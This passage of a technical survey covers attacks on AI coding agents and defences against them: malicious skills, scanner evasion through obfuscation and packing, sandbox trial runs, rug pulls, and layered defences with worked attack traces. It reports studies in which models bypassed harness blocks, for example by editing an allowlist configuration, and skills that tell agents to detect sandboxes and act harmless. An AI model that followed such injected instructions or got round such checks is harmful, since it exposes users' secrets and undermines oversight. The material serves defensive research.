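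These settings block one way for a package to run code directly, but the rest of the package can still run when the agent uses it. They would not have affected the package in 0DIN's attack, because its hostile script ran only after installation.

Some legitimate packages need install scripts to compile a component or download one for the user's type of computer. A practical policy is to block scripts by default and keep a short list of packages that may run them. If a package fails because its script was blocked, an agent may undermine this policy through ordinary troubleshooting, by reinstalling the package with scripts turned on. With npm, this only requires adding an option to the command, so a permission gate should treat that option as a separate request.

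Turning off dynamic context in Claude Code has a similar effect on commands embedded in a skill's text, but it would not stop the agent from running a malicious script that came with a skill.

### Scanners and how SkillCloak evades them

A static scanner examines a skill's files without running them. Some look for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads a program or a path to stored passwords. Others give the files to a language model and ask for a verdict, and several do both.

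Ji and colleagues tested eight scanners on 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of the OpenClaw marketplace. They assumed the attacker could read each scanner's rules and prompts, which is realistic because all eight are open source. They then built SkillCloak, which disguises a malicious skill without changing what it does.

SkillCloak's first method, structural obfuscation, rewrites whatever the scanner flags. For instance, one scanner flagged any line containing both the download command `curl` and an `http` address, so splitting the line avoided the warning. SkillCloak rescans the skill after each edit and keeps the edit only if the number of warnings falls and the essential parts of the attack remain.

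The second method, packing, encodes the entire original skill and hides it in a folder or file type that the scanner ignores. The scanner finds only harmless instructions and a small decoding program. When the agent uses the skill, it runs the decoder to restore the original instructions and then follows them.

Packing evaded each of the six scanners run on the full collection at least 96% of the time. The researchers tested the other two scanners, which use a language model and cost more to run, on a random sample of 100 skills, and packing evaded them more than 90% of the time. Obfuscation was less reliable, but it worked more than 80% of the time against five of the first six scanners and 67.7% of the time against the other. These rates cover only skills that a scanner had flagged before they were disguised, so they leave out any malicious skills it had already missed.

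Every scanner in the study skipped some folders, file types or portions of text, partly to save money and partly to avoid false alarms. Reading everything would remove some hiding places, but the scanner would still have to decode the packed skill. A marketplace could refuse any skill with unreadable data in an unusual place, though this would also block some legitimate ones.

Users would probably not notice the disguise from how a skill performs. The researchers also disguised the ordinary skills in a benchmark of 87 tasks, and neither Codex with GPT-5.4 nor Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did measurably worse with them. This suggests that both agents were generally willing to run an unexplained decoder, which might have alerted a cautious person.

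A clean scan shows only that no rule matched in the files the scanner read. Ji and colleagues recommend scanners as a lightweight first filter but advise against relying on them to decide whether to trust a skill.

### Trial runs with SkillDetonate

However an attacker disguises a theft, the program has to read the secret and send it somewhere. SkillDetonate, built by the same researchers, looks for these actions. It has an agent use the skill in a sandbox and monitors the requests that reach the operating system.

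When the agent or one of its programs opens a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, SkillDetonate returns a unique marker instead of the contents and tracks where the marker goes. If a program reads marked data, SkillDetonate treats everything that program writes afterwards as marked, so encoding or encrypting the data does not hide it. The model also receives only the marker, so if the marker appears in a later command, the data must have come from the sensitive file.

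SkillDetonate raises an alarm if marked data goes to a network address outside a trusted list, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source. To catch packed skills, it watches for instruction files that appear during the run and gives them to the agent to follow. Without this feature, its detection rate for packed skills fell from 95.3% to 30.0%.

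The researchers compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with a language-model agent that they simply asked whether each skill was malicious. They used synthetic attacks from a benchmark called SkillJect and real malicious skills from another collection, MalSkillBench:

| Malicious skills detected | Cisco's scanner | Agent asked for a verdict | SkillDetonate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, original | 64.0% | 55.3% | 98.0% |
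| Synthetic, obfuscated | 5.3% | 52.0% | 96.7% |
| Synthetic, packed | 24.0% | 78.7% | 95.3% |
| Real, original | 98.6% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| Real, obfuscated | 10.1% | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| Real, packed | 9.6% | 56.6% | 90.5% |
| **Harmless skills wrongly flagged** | 11.3% | 14.0% | 2.0% |

SkillDetonate detected about 97% of the synthetic attacks and 87% of the real ones, averaged over the three forms. It also caught 89.3% of synthetic attacks disguised with VulMask, an evasion method from another research group. Cisco's scanner did better on undisguised real skills, so running both would make sense. A scan takes about 21 seconds and a trial run about two and a half minutes.

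SkillDetonate's detection rate on real attacks is probably somewhat higher than it would be in a marketplace. The researchers started with 703 real skills and removed 81 whose attacks they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox, but a marketplace would have to deal with those skills too. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its detection rate would have been about 77%.

SkillDetonate wrongly flagged three of 150 harmless skills. This 2% false-positive rate is low, but it comes from a small test and could still be a burden for a large marketplace. If 1% of 40,000 skills were malicious and SkillDetonate performed as well as it did on the real attacks, it would catch about 350 of the 400 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 790 harmless ones. Fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct, so people would still have to examine each flagged skill.

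### What a trial run can miss

In most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out during the trial, so there was no harmful action to detect. The standard version of SkillDetonate uses a DeepSeek model, and a user's agent running a different model might follow a malicious instruction that this one ignores. Ji and colleagues suggest training a special agent to follow every instruction in a skill, so that the trial covers more of what the skill could do.

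Other attacks failed because the sandbox lacked something they needed, such as an API key or a server that was still online. A few took longer than the 15-minute limit.

An attacker can also design a skill to appear harmless during a trial. Ordinary malware has long checked for signs of a test environment, and a skill can instruct the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox and, if so, skip the harmful steps. More realistic sandboxes and repeated runs would make this evasion harder, but no number of trials can show that a program will never do harm.

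SkillDetonate would miss some kinds of harm. The malicious review skill that ClawGuard failed to stop favoured environmentally friendly companies, but it needed no secrets, suspicious programs or unusual network connections. SkillDetonate would therefore not flag it, even if the trial agent wrote a biased review.

### Changes after approval

A trial run also can't test later versions of an extension. An attacker can publish an extension that works as advertised, wait until people trust it, and then make it malicious. Help Net Security presents a skill built by AIR, which reached more than 26,000 agents, as evidence that this attack works.

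The attacker may not need to change the extension's files. A skill can direct the agent to a web page for its latest instructions, and the author can rewrite that page after the review. The skill's hash stays the same, so pinning does not detect the change. The DNS record in 0DIN's attack created the same problem for anyone reviewing the repository. A stricter marketplace could require skills to include all their instructions, and egress control could stop the agent from fetching more.

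To detect changes to a skill's files, Ji and colleagues suggest recording a hash when the scanner examines the skill and checking it again before every run. They say this would counter packing, because a skill that has unpacked itself no longer matches its hash. But if the harness checks only before each run, the attack could succeed on the first run, because the skill unpacks itself after the check. The check would also block skills that update themselves legitimately, and it would not help against obfuscation, where the version that passed the scan is already malicious.

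A harness can catch a rug pull, where an MCP server changes its tool descriptions after approval, by storing a hash of each approved description dᵃ and comparing it with the description d the server currently provides:

H(d) ≠ H(dᵃ) → withhold the tool and ask the user again

The comparison must also cover the names and descriptions of the tool's inputs, and it must run every time the server sends a new list of tools.

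Hashing would reliably detect a change in the text, but someone still has to decide whether the change is harmful, because a corrected spelling mistake and a new instruction to send out passwords would both change the hash. Users approve almost every prompt they see, so a second approval request may offer little protection unless such requests are rare and show exactly what changed.

A malicious server could also change what its tools do without changing their descriptions. The user can pin the program if the server runs on their own computer, but if it runs on the publisher's computer, the user cannot check which program answered a request. Comparing the tool's responses with an earlier hash would not help, because they are supposed to differ from one call to the next.

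Pinning an extension leaves its known flaws in place until someone updates the pin. Automatic updates fix flaws quickly but can also deliver malicious code quickly. An organisation with enough staff can review each new version before updating the pin, whereas someone who leaves automatic updates on relies on the marketplace to have reviewed it.

### Why these checks do not work for ordinary content

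An agent installs a few extensions and may use them for months, so it is reasonable to spend several minutes vetting each one. It reads far more web pages, issues and error reports, often only once. Nobody has reviewed an error report before the agent opens it, so there is no approved version to pin. An earlier version of a web page could be pinned, but that wouldn't help an agent looking for current information.

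Checking the publisher does not help much either. Sentry's key is public, so it does not identify the sender of a report. GitHub records which account opened an issue, but a public project accepts issues from strangers. A company can limit an agent to content from its own employees, as Meta suggests for one of its internal agents, but then the agent cannot help with bugs that customers report.

Of these checks, only scanning carries over, in the form of the detectors used for input isolation. An attacker can get past these detectors, as with skill scanners, by rewriting the text until it passes.

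A trial run is possible in principle, but two and a half minutes is a long time to wait for each web page. The result would also depend on the user's request and the tools available, so the trial would have to reproduce the developer's task.

Someone who suspects that a plugin is malicious can refuse to install it and usually loses little. But a developer investigating a crash may need the agent to read a suspicious report precisely because it is suspicious. In that case, the harness has to let the agent read the report and limit what it does afterwards.

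Project instruction files are an exception, because they arrive as content but behave more like an extension. A team can require a reviewer to approve every change to AGENTS.md and can pin the repository to a version it has checked. This protects the team's own project, but a developer who has just downloaded a stranger's repository would have to review its instruction files before starting the agent.

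## One attack of each class against a layered defence

A developer can combine these defences so that an attack that gets past one may still fail against the next. How much this helps depends on how many of the layers the attack has to get past.

### The setup

Suppose a developer uses a coding agent on a laptop to maintain a web application, with six layers of defence:

| Layer | Configuration |
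| --- | --- |
| Input detector | Scans tool outputs and removes passages that look like injected instructions, but does not scan skills or tool descriptions |
| Classifier gate | Reads the developer's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not tool outputs or edits inside the project |
| Sandbox | Lets the agent's shell commands write only in the project, and hides the folders that hold SSH keys and browser passwords |
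| Egress allowlist | Lets those commands reach GitHub and the npm registry, with approval for any other host lasting for one command |
| Secrets proxy | Holds the developer's GitHub token and gives commands a placeholder |
| Pinned extensions | Make the harness install only the exact version that a reviewer approved |

The sandbox and allowlist cover only the agent's shell commands. Hooks, MCP servers and extension installers run outside them with the developer's full privileges.

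*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for AI agents in healthcare, with kernel isolation, a credential proxy, network egress rules and labels on untrusted text. It calls the labels the most brittle layer. If an injection gets past them, the proxy still withholds the raw secrets, the egress rules block unauthorised destinations, and the kernel isolation limits what a command can damage.

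### A false error report

The developer asks the agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. One of them is a false report like Tenet's, with a command that downloads and runs an npm package. Pinning has no effect here, because the report arrives through the genuine Sentry server at its approved version.

The detector is the first layer that can act. If it recognises the fake advice as an injection, it removes the command and the attack ends. If the report looks enough like ordinary advice to get past the detector, it enters the context and the model may propose the command. The gate does not receive the report, but it can compare the command with the developer's request, which did not include this package. The mismatch is a good reason to block the command, although installing packages is a normal part of fixing bugs.

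If the gate allows the command, the download succeeds, because the npm registry is on the allowlist. The package then runs inside the sandbox. It cannot open the developer's SSH keys, it finds a placeholder instead of the GitHub token, and it cannot connect to the attacker's server.

The remaining damage could be serious. The package can read the whole project, including any passwords in its `.env` file, and could upload them to the attacker's own GitHub account. It can send GitHub any request the developer's token permits. It can also change a build script that the developer later runs outside the sandbox. Keeping passwords out of the project and limiting the token's permissions would reduce the damage but not protect build scripts.

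### A skill with an install-time command

The developer finds a skill for publishing releases and installs it by typing the harness's install command in a terminal. The skill's package includes an install script that searches the laptop for keys and sends them to the attacker.

The first layer that can stop the attack is the pin and the review behind it. If the attacker added the script after the review, the files do not match the pin and the harness rejects them. If the script was already there and the reviewer missed it, the pin only ensures that every user gets the same malicious script.

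Most of the other layers never encounter the script. The script adds no text to the context for the detector to scan, and the model proposes no action for the gate to check. It runs outside the sandbox, so the file limits and the allowlist don't apply. The proxy keeps the GitHub token out of the files the script is likely to search, but the script runs under the same user account and may be able to find the proxy's copy.

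The attacker can therefore take SSH keys, browser passwords and anything else the developer's account can read, and can add a program that starts at every login. Tests of runtime defences can leave out the installation stage. Ruan and colleagues, for example, tested HARD against poisoned skills that were already in place when each test began, so their 10.2% attack success rate does not cover installation.

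If the developer asked the agent to install the skill with a shell command, the gate would evaluate that command and the script would start inside the sandbox. But the sandbox would stop the installer from writing to the folder where the harness keeps its skills, so the agent would probably ask to run the installer outside the sandbox. A more reliable option is to run the whole harness, including its installers, in a virtual machine. The script could then reach only what the developer had put there, such as the project and the harness's own credentials.

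### An archive that hijacks an import

The developer now asks the agent to summarise a website whose owner uses Rehberger's method. In this method, the agent downloads an archive containing a file that Python loads in place of a standard module.

As in Rehberger's test, the detector finds nothing to remove. The gate is the first layer that could stop the attack, by blocking the download, but it probably won't, because the developer asked about this site. The allowlist is more likely to stop the attack, since the site is not on it and someone has to approve the connection. However, the developer's request makes approval likely, and an attacker who stored the archive on GitHub would not need approval.

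Once the agent has unpacked the archive, the gate does not receive the attacker's file. Pinning does not apply because the archive is not an extension. The attacker's code runs inside the sandbox, where it cannot read the SSH keys or the real GitHub token. It also cannot fetch more code from the attacker's site, because the approval covered only the download. If approvals lasted for the whole session, the code could connect to that site to receive commands and send out the project.

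The remaining damage is much the same as with the false report, because the code can still alter the project's scripts and send data through GitHub. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic, replying to Rehberger, described operating-system isolation with egress control as the real boundary. This account is second-hand, but it fits the trace, in which the sandbox, the allowlist and the proxy provide most of the protection.

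### Which layers affect which attacks

The table shows four classes of attack against the same setup. "Stops" means a layer blocks the stated step whenever the layer works as designed, and "limits" means the layer reduces the attack's chance of success or the damage it does.

| Layer | Injection in outside content | Hostile text in an extension | Extension code that runs automatically | Planted environment |
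| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input detector | Limits: removes some injections, but attackers can reword them | No effect: does not scan this text | No effect: the code does not enter the context | No effect: the text contains no hostile instruction |
| Classifier gate | Limits: can block actions the user did not request | Limits: can block harmful actions, unless they look like part of the extension's job | No effect: the model proposes no action | Limits: evaluates the command, but not the files it loads |
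| Sandbox | Limits: protects files outside the project | Limits: confines shell commands, but not MCP servers | No effect: the code runs outside it | Limits: protects files outside the project |
| Egress allowlist | Limits: blocks unapproved hosts, but data can leave through approved ones | Limits: restricts shell commands, but not MCP servers | No effect: the code can connect directly | Limits: blocks unapproved hosts, but the attacker can use approved ones |
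| Secrets proxy | Stops theft of the token by a command, but not its misuse | Stops theft of the token by a command, but not its misuse | Limits: makes the token harder to find, but leaves other keys exposed | Stops theft of the token by a command, but not its misuse |
| Pinned extensions | No effect: the content is not part of an extension | Stops changes to the files after review, but not text that was already hostile | Stops changes to the files after review, but not code that was already hostile | No effect: the project or archive is not an extension |

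### The arithmetic of layers

Layers are attractive because multiplying small error rates gives a much smaller one. If layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ, and the layers fail independently, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance of getting past all n of them as:

P = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Suppose the detector misses 20% of injections and the gate misses 7% of the harmful actions that follow. Both rates are invented for this example. Together the two layers let through 0.20 × 0.07 = 0.014, or 1.4%. But an attacker can try more than once, and the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is:

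1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 76%

About 50 tries would give the attacker an even chance.

If the errors are not independent, the second rate has to be the gate's miss rate for the injections that got past the detector:

P = P(detector misses) × P(gate misses, given that the detector missed)

In the worst case, every injection that gets past the gate also gets past the detector. P is then 7%, five times the earlier figure, and an attacker who made 100 independent tries would almost certainly succeed at least once.

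*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a set of 174 written rules and four language-model judges on 560 actions that a gate should block, to measure how much their errors overlap. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.4% of the time, close to the actual rate of 1.3%. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the expected rate was 1.1%, but both missed the same action 5.2% of the time.

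Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

P is the observed joint miss rate, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. The rules and the judge together counted as about two layers. A layer's own accuracy poorly predicted how much it added. For example, extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

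This is good evidence for combining different kinds of check, but Yang used a fixed set of actions, with no attacker adapting to the gates. Yang's layers also all check the same proposed action. A detector checks the incoming text and a gate checks the resulting action, so their errors might overlap less than those of two judges.

An adaptive attacker can make the errors overlap on purpose. The invented 20% and 7% are averages over many attacks, but the attacker needs only one that gets past both layers. An attacker who practises on copies of the layers would find one after about 71 random tries on average (1 ÷ 0.014), without alerting the victim. If the layers respond consistently, the attacker can then use the same text against every developer with that setup and succeed nearly every time. A sensible starting point is wording that resembles ordinary work, like the fake invoice that PIGuard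 let through, because it may get past the gate as well as the detector.

Short tests can also underestimate the miss rate. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often attacks made a model leak secrets. With prompt sandwiching, the leak rate was 0.4% over 25 rounds but 3.8% over 277. Combining several defences that relied on the model still allowed some leaks but kept the worst severity score to 0.10, compared with at least 0.9 for each defence alone. On its own, a filter on the model's output prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks.

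The product of 1.4% is irrelevant to the install script, because neither the detector nor the gate has anything to evaluate. Suppose that one attack in ten takes a route like this and always succeeds, which is another invented figure. The overall success rate is:

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.014) ≈ 11.3%

Even a perfect detector would lower this only to 10%. A developer in this position would gain more from confining the installer.

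### Where attacks stopped in one experiment

An overall attack success rate does not show which layer stopped the failed attacks. To find out, Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded the traffic between harnesses and models. In this October study, an attacker used A2A, a protocol agents use to communicate, to send the target agent tasks meant to make it install a program that would take the attacker's commands directly. Han ran each combination of three harnesses, five models and three versions of the attack 20 times.

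| Outcome | Share of 900 runs |
| --- | --- |
| The model refused or did only the harmless part | 50.1% |
| The model began the attack but then stopped | 13.8% |
| The model complied but the harness blocked the attack | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 27.0% |

The model complied fully in 325 runs, and the harness blocked only 82 of them (about a quarter), partly because models often found another way to do what the harness had refused. When the Hermes harness rejected a file edit, the model wrote the file through the terminal. When the OpenClaw harness blocked a command that was not on its allowlist, the model edited the configuration file directly.

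The harness still made a large difference in some cases. With one model and one version of the attack, every attempt succeeded in Claude Code and none did in OpenClaw, even though the model never refused outright there.

Attacks succeeded 12% of the time in Hermes, 24% in OpenClaw and 45% in Claude Code. Hermes labels A2A messages with a warning that the sender is untrusted, while OpenClaw labels them only with how they arrived. Claude Code has no built-in A2A support and added no label. It also ran with other companies' models, so its result does not describe Claude Code as it is usually used.

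Han tested the warning separately, with 20 runs for each condition. Replacing it with neutral text raised the attack success rate in Hermes from 0% to 60%. Adding a similar warning to a malicious tool's description reduced the rate from 95% to 0%. These are large effects, but Han chose a model and attack for which results had differed greatly between harnesses, and the attacks did not adapt to the warnings. Similar labels did little against the tuned attacks on spotlighting. The overall 27% is not an estimate of real-world risk, because Han designed the attacks to produce a range of outcomes.

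### Where MCP defences are concentrated

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, April 2026) maps 49 attacks on systems that use MCP against 13 defences. For each attack, it identifies the earliest place where a defence could prevent the attack and a fallback in case that defence fails. For a rug pull, the earliest place is the registry that lists the server. But a registry can examine only what the publisher submits, so the fallback is the harness, which can observe the tool's later behaviour.

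They found that most protection surrounds tools, such as scanners that read tool descriptions. They found much less in the harness, in the network connections between agents and servers, and in the supply chain that delivers extensions. This matches the install-script trace, where nearly every layer was in the wrong place.

The mapping records intended coverage, so a defence counts if it is in a position to detect, block or constrain an attack, however often it would fail. The paper describes the supply chain as among the best-protected layers in one passage and as underdefended in another. It is clearer that few defences cover network connections, although the text lists only one with any coverage and a table lists three.

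### The costs of more layers

A harmless action, like an attack, has to get past every layer, so wrong blocks add up across layers. If three layers each wrongly block 2% of harmless actions (another invented rate) and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Wrong blocks also add up over a long task. A gate that wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions would interrupt about 18% of tasks with 50 actions.

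Sending doubtful actions to the developer avoids some of these failures, but it can make a gate look safer than it is. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch or a miss. Users approve almost every request, so counting all referrals as catches would overstate how many dangerous actions are stopped.

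Every layer also needs upkeep. Someone has to review new versions before changing a pin, add hosts to the allowlist and update the detector as attackers find ways past it. Ruan and colleagues argue that diagnosing failures by hand takes a lot of work and is hard to scale, and they designed HARD to automate the revisions. Agents protected by HARD scored 91.9% to 95.0% on ordinary tasks, so automatic revision doesn't have to make an agent much less useful.

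A gate can also change without its owner doing anything. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but the service supplied Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field recorded with each call. An organisation that had measured its gate's miss rate could therefore be relying on a different model from the one it tested without noticing.

*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) found that several defences made agents more susceptible to indirect prompt injection, and attributes this to distraction. Defences can also obstruct the response to an attack already under way, as when auto mode kept the agent from stopping Rehberger's malicious process. Testing a gate only on dangerous actions would not reveal this problem.
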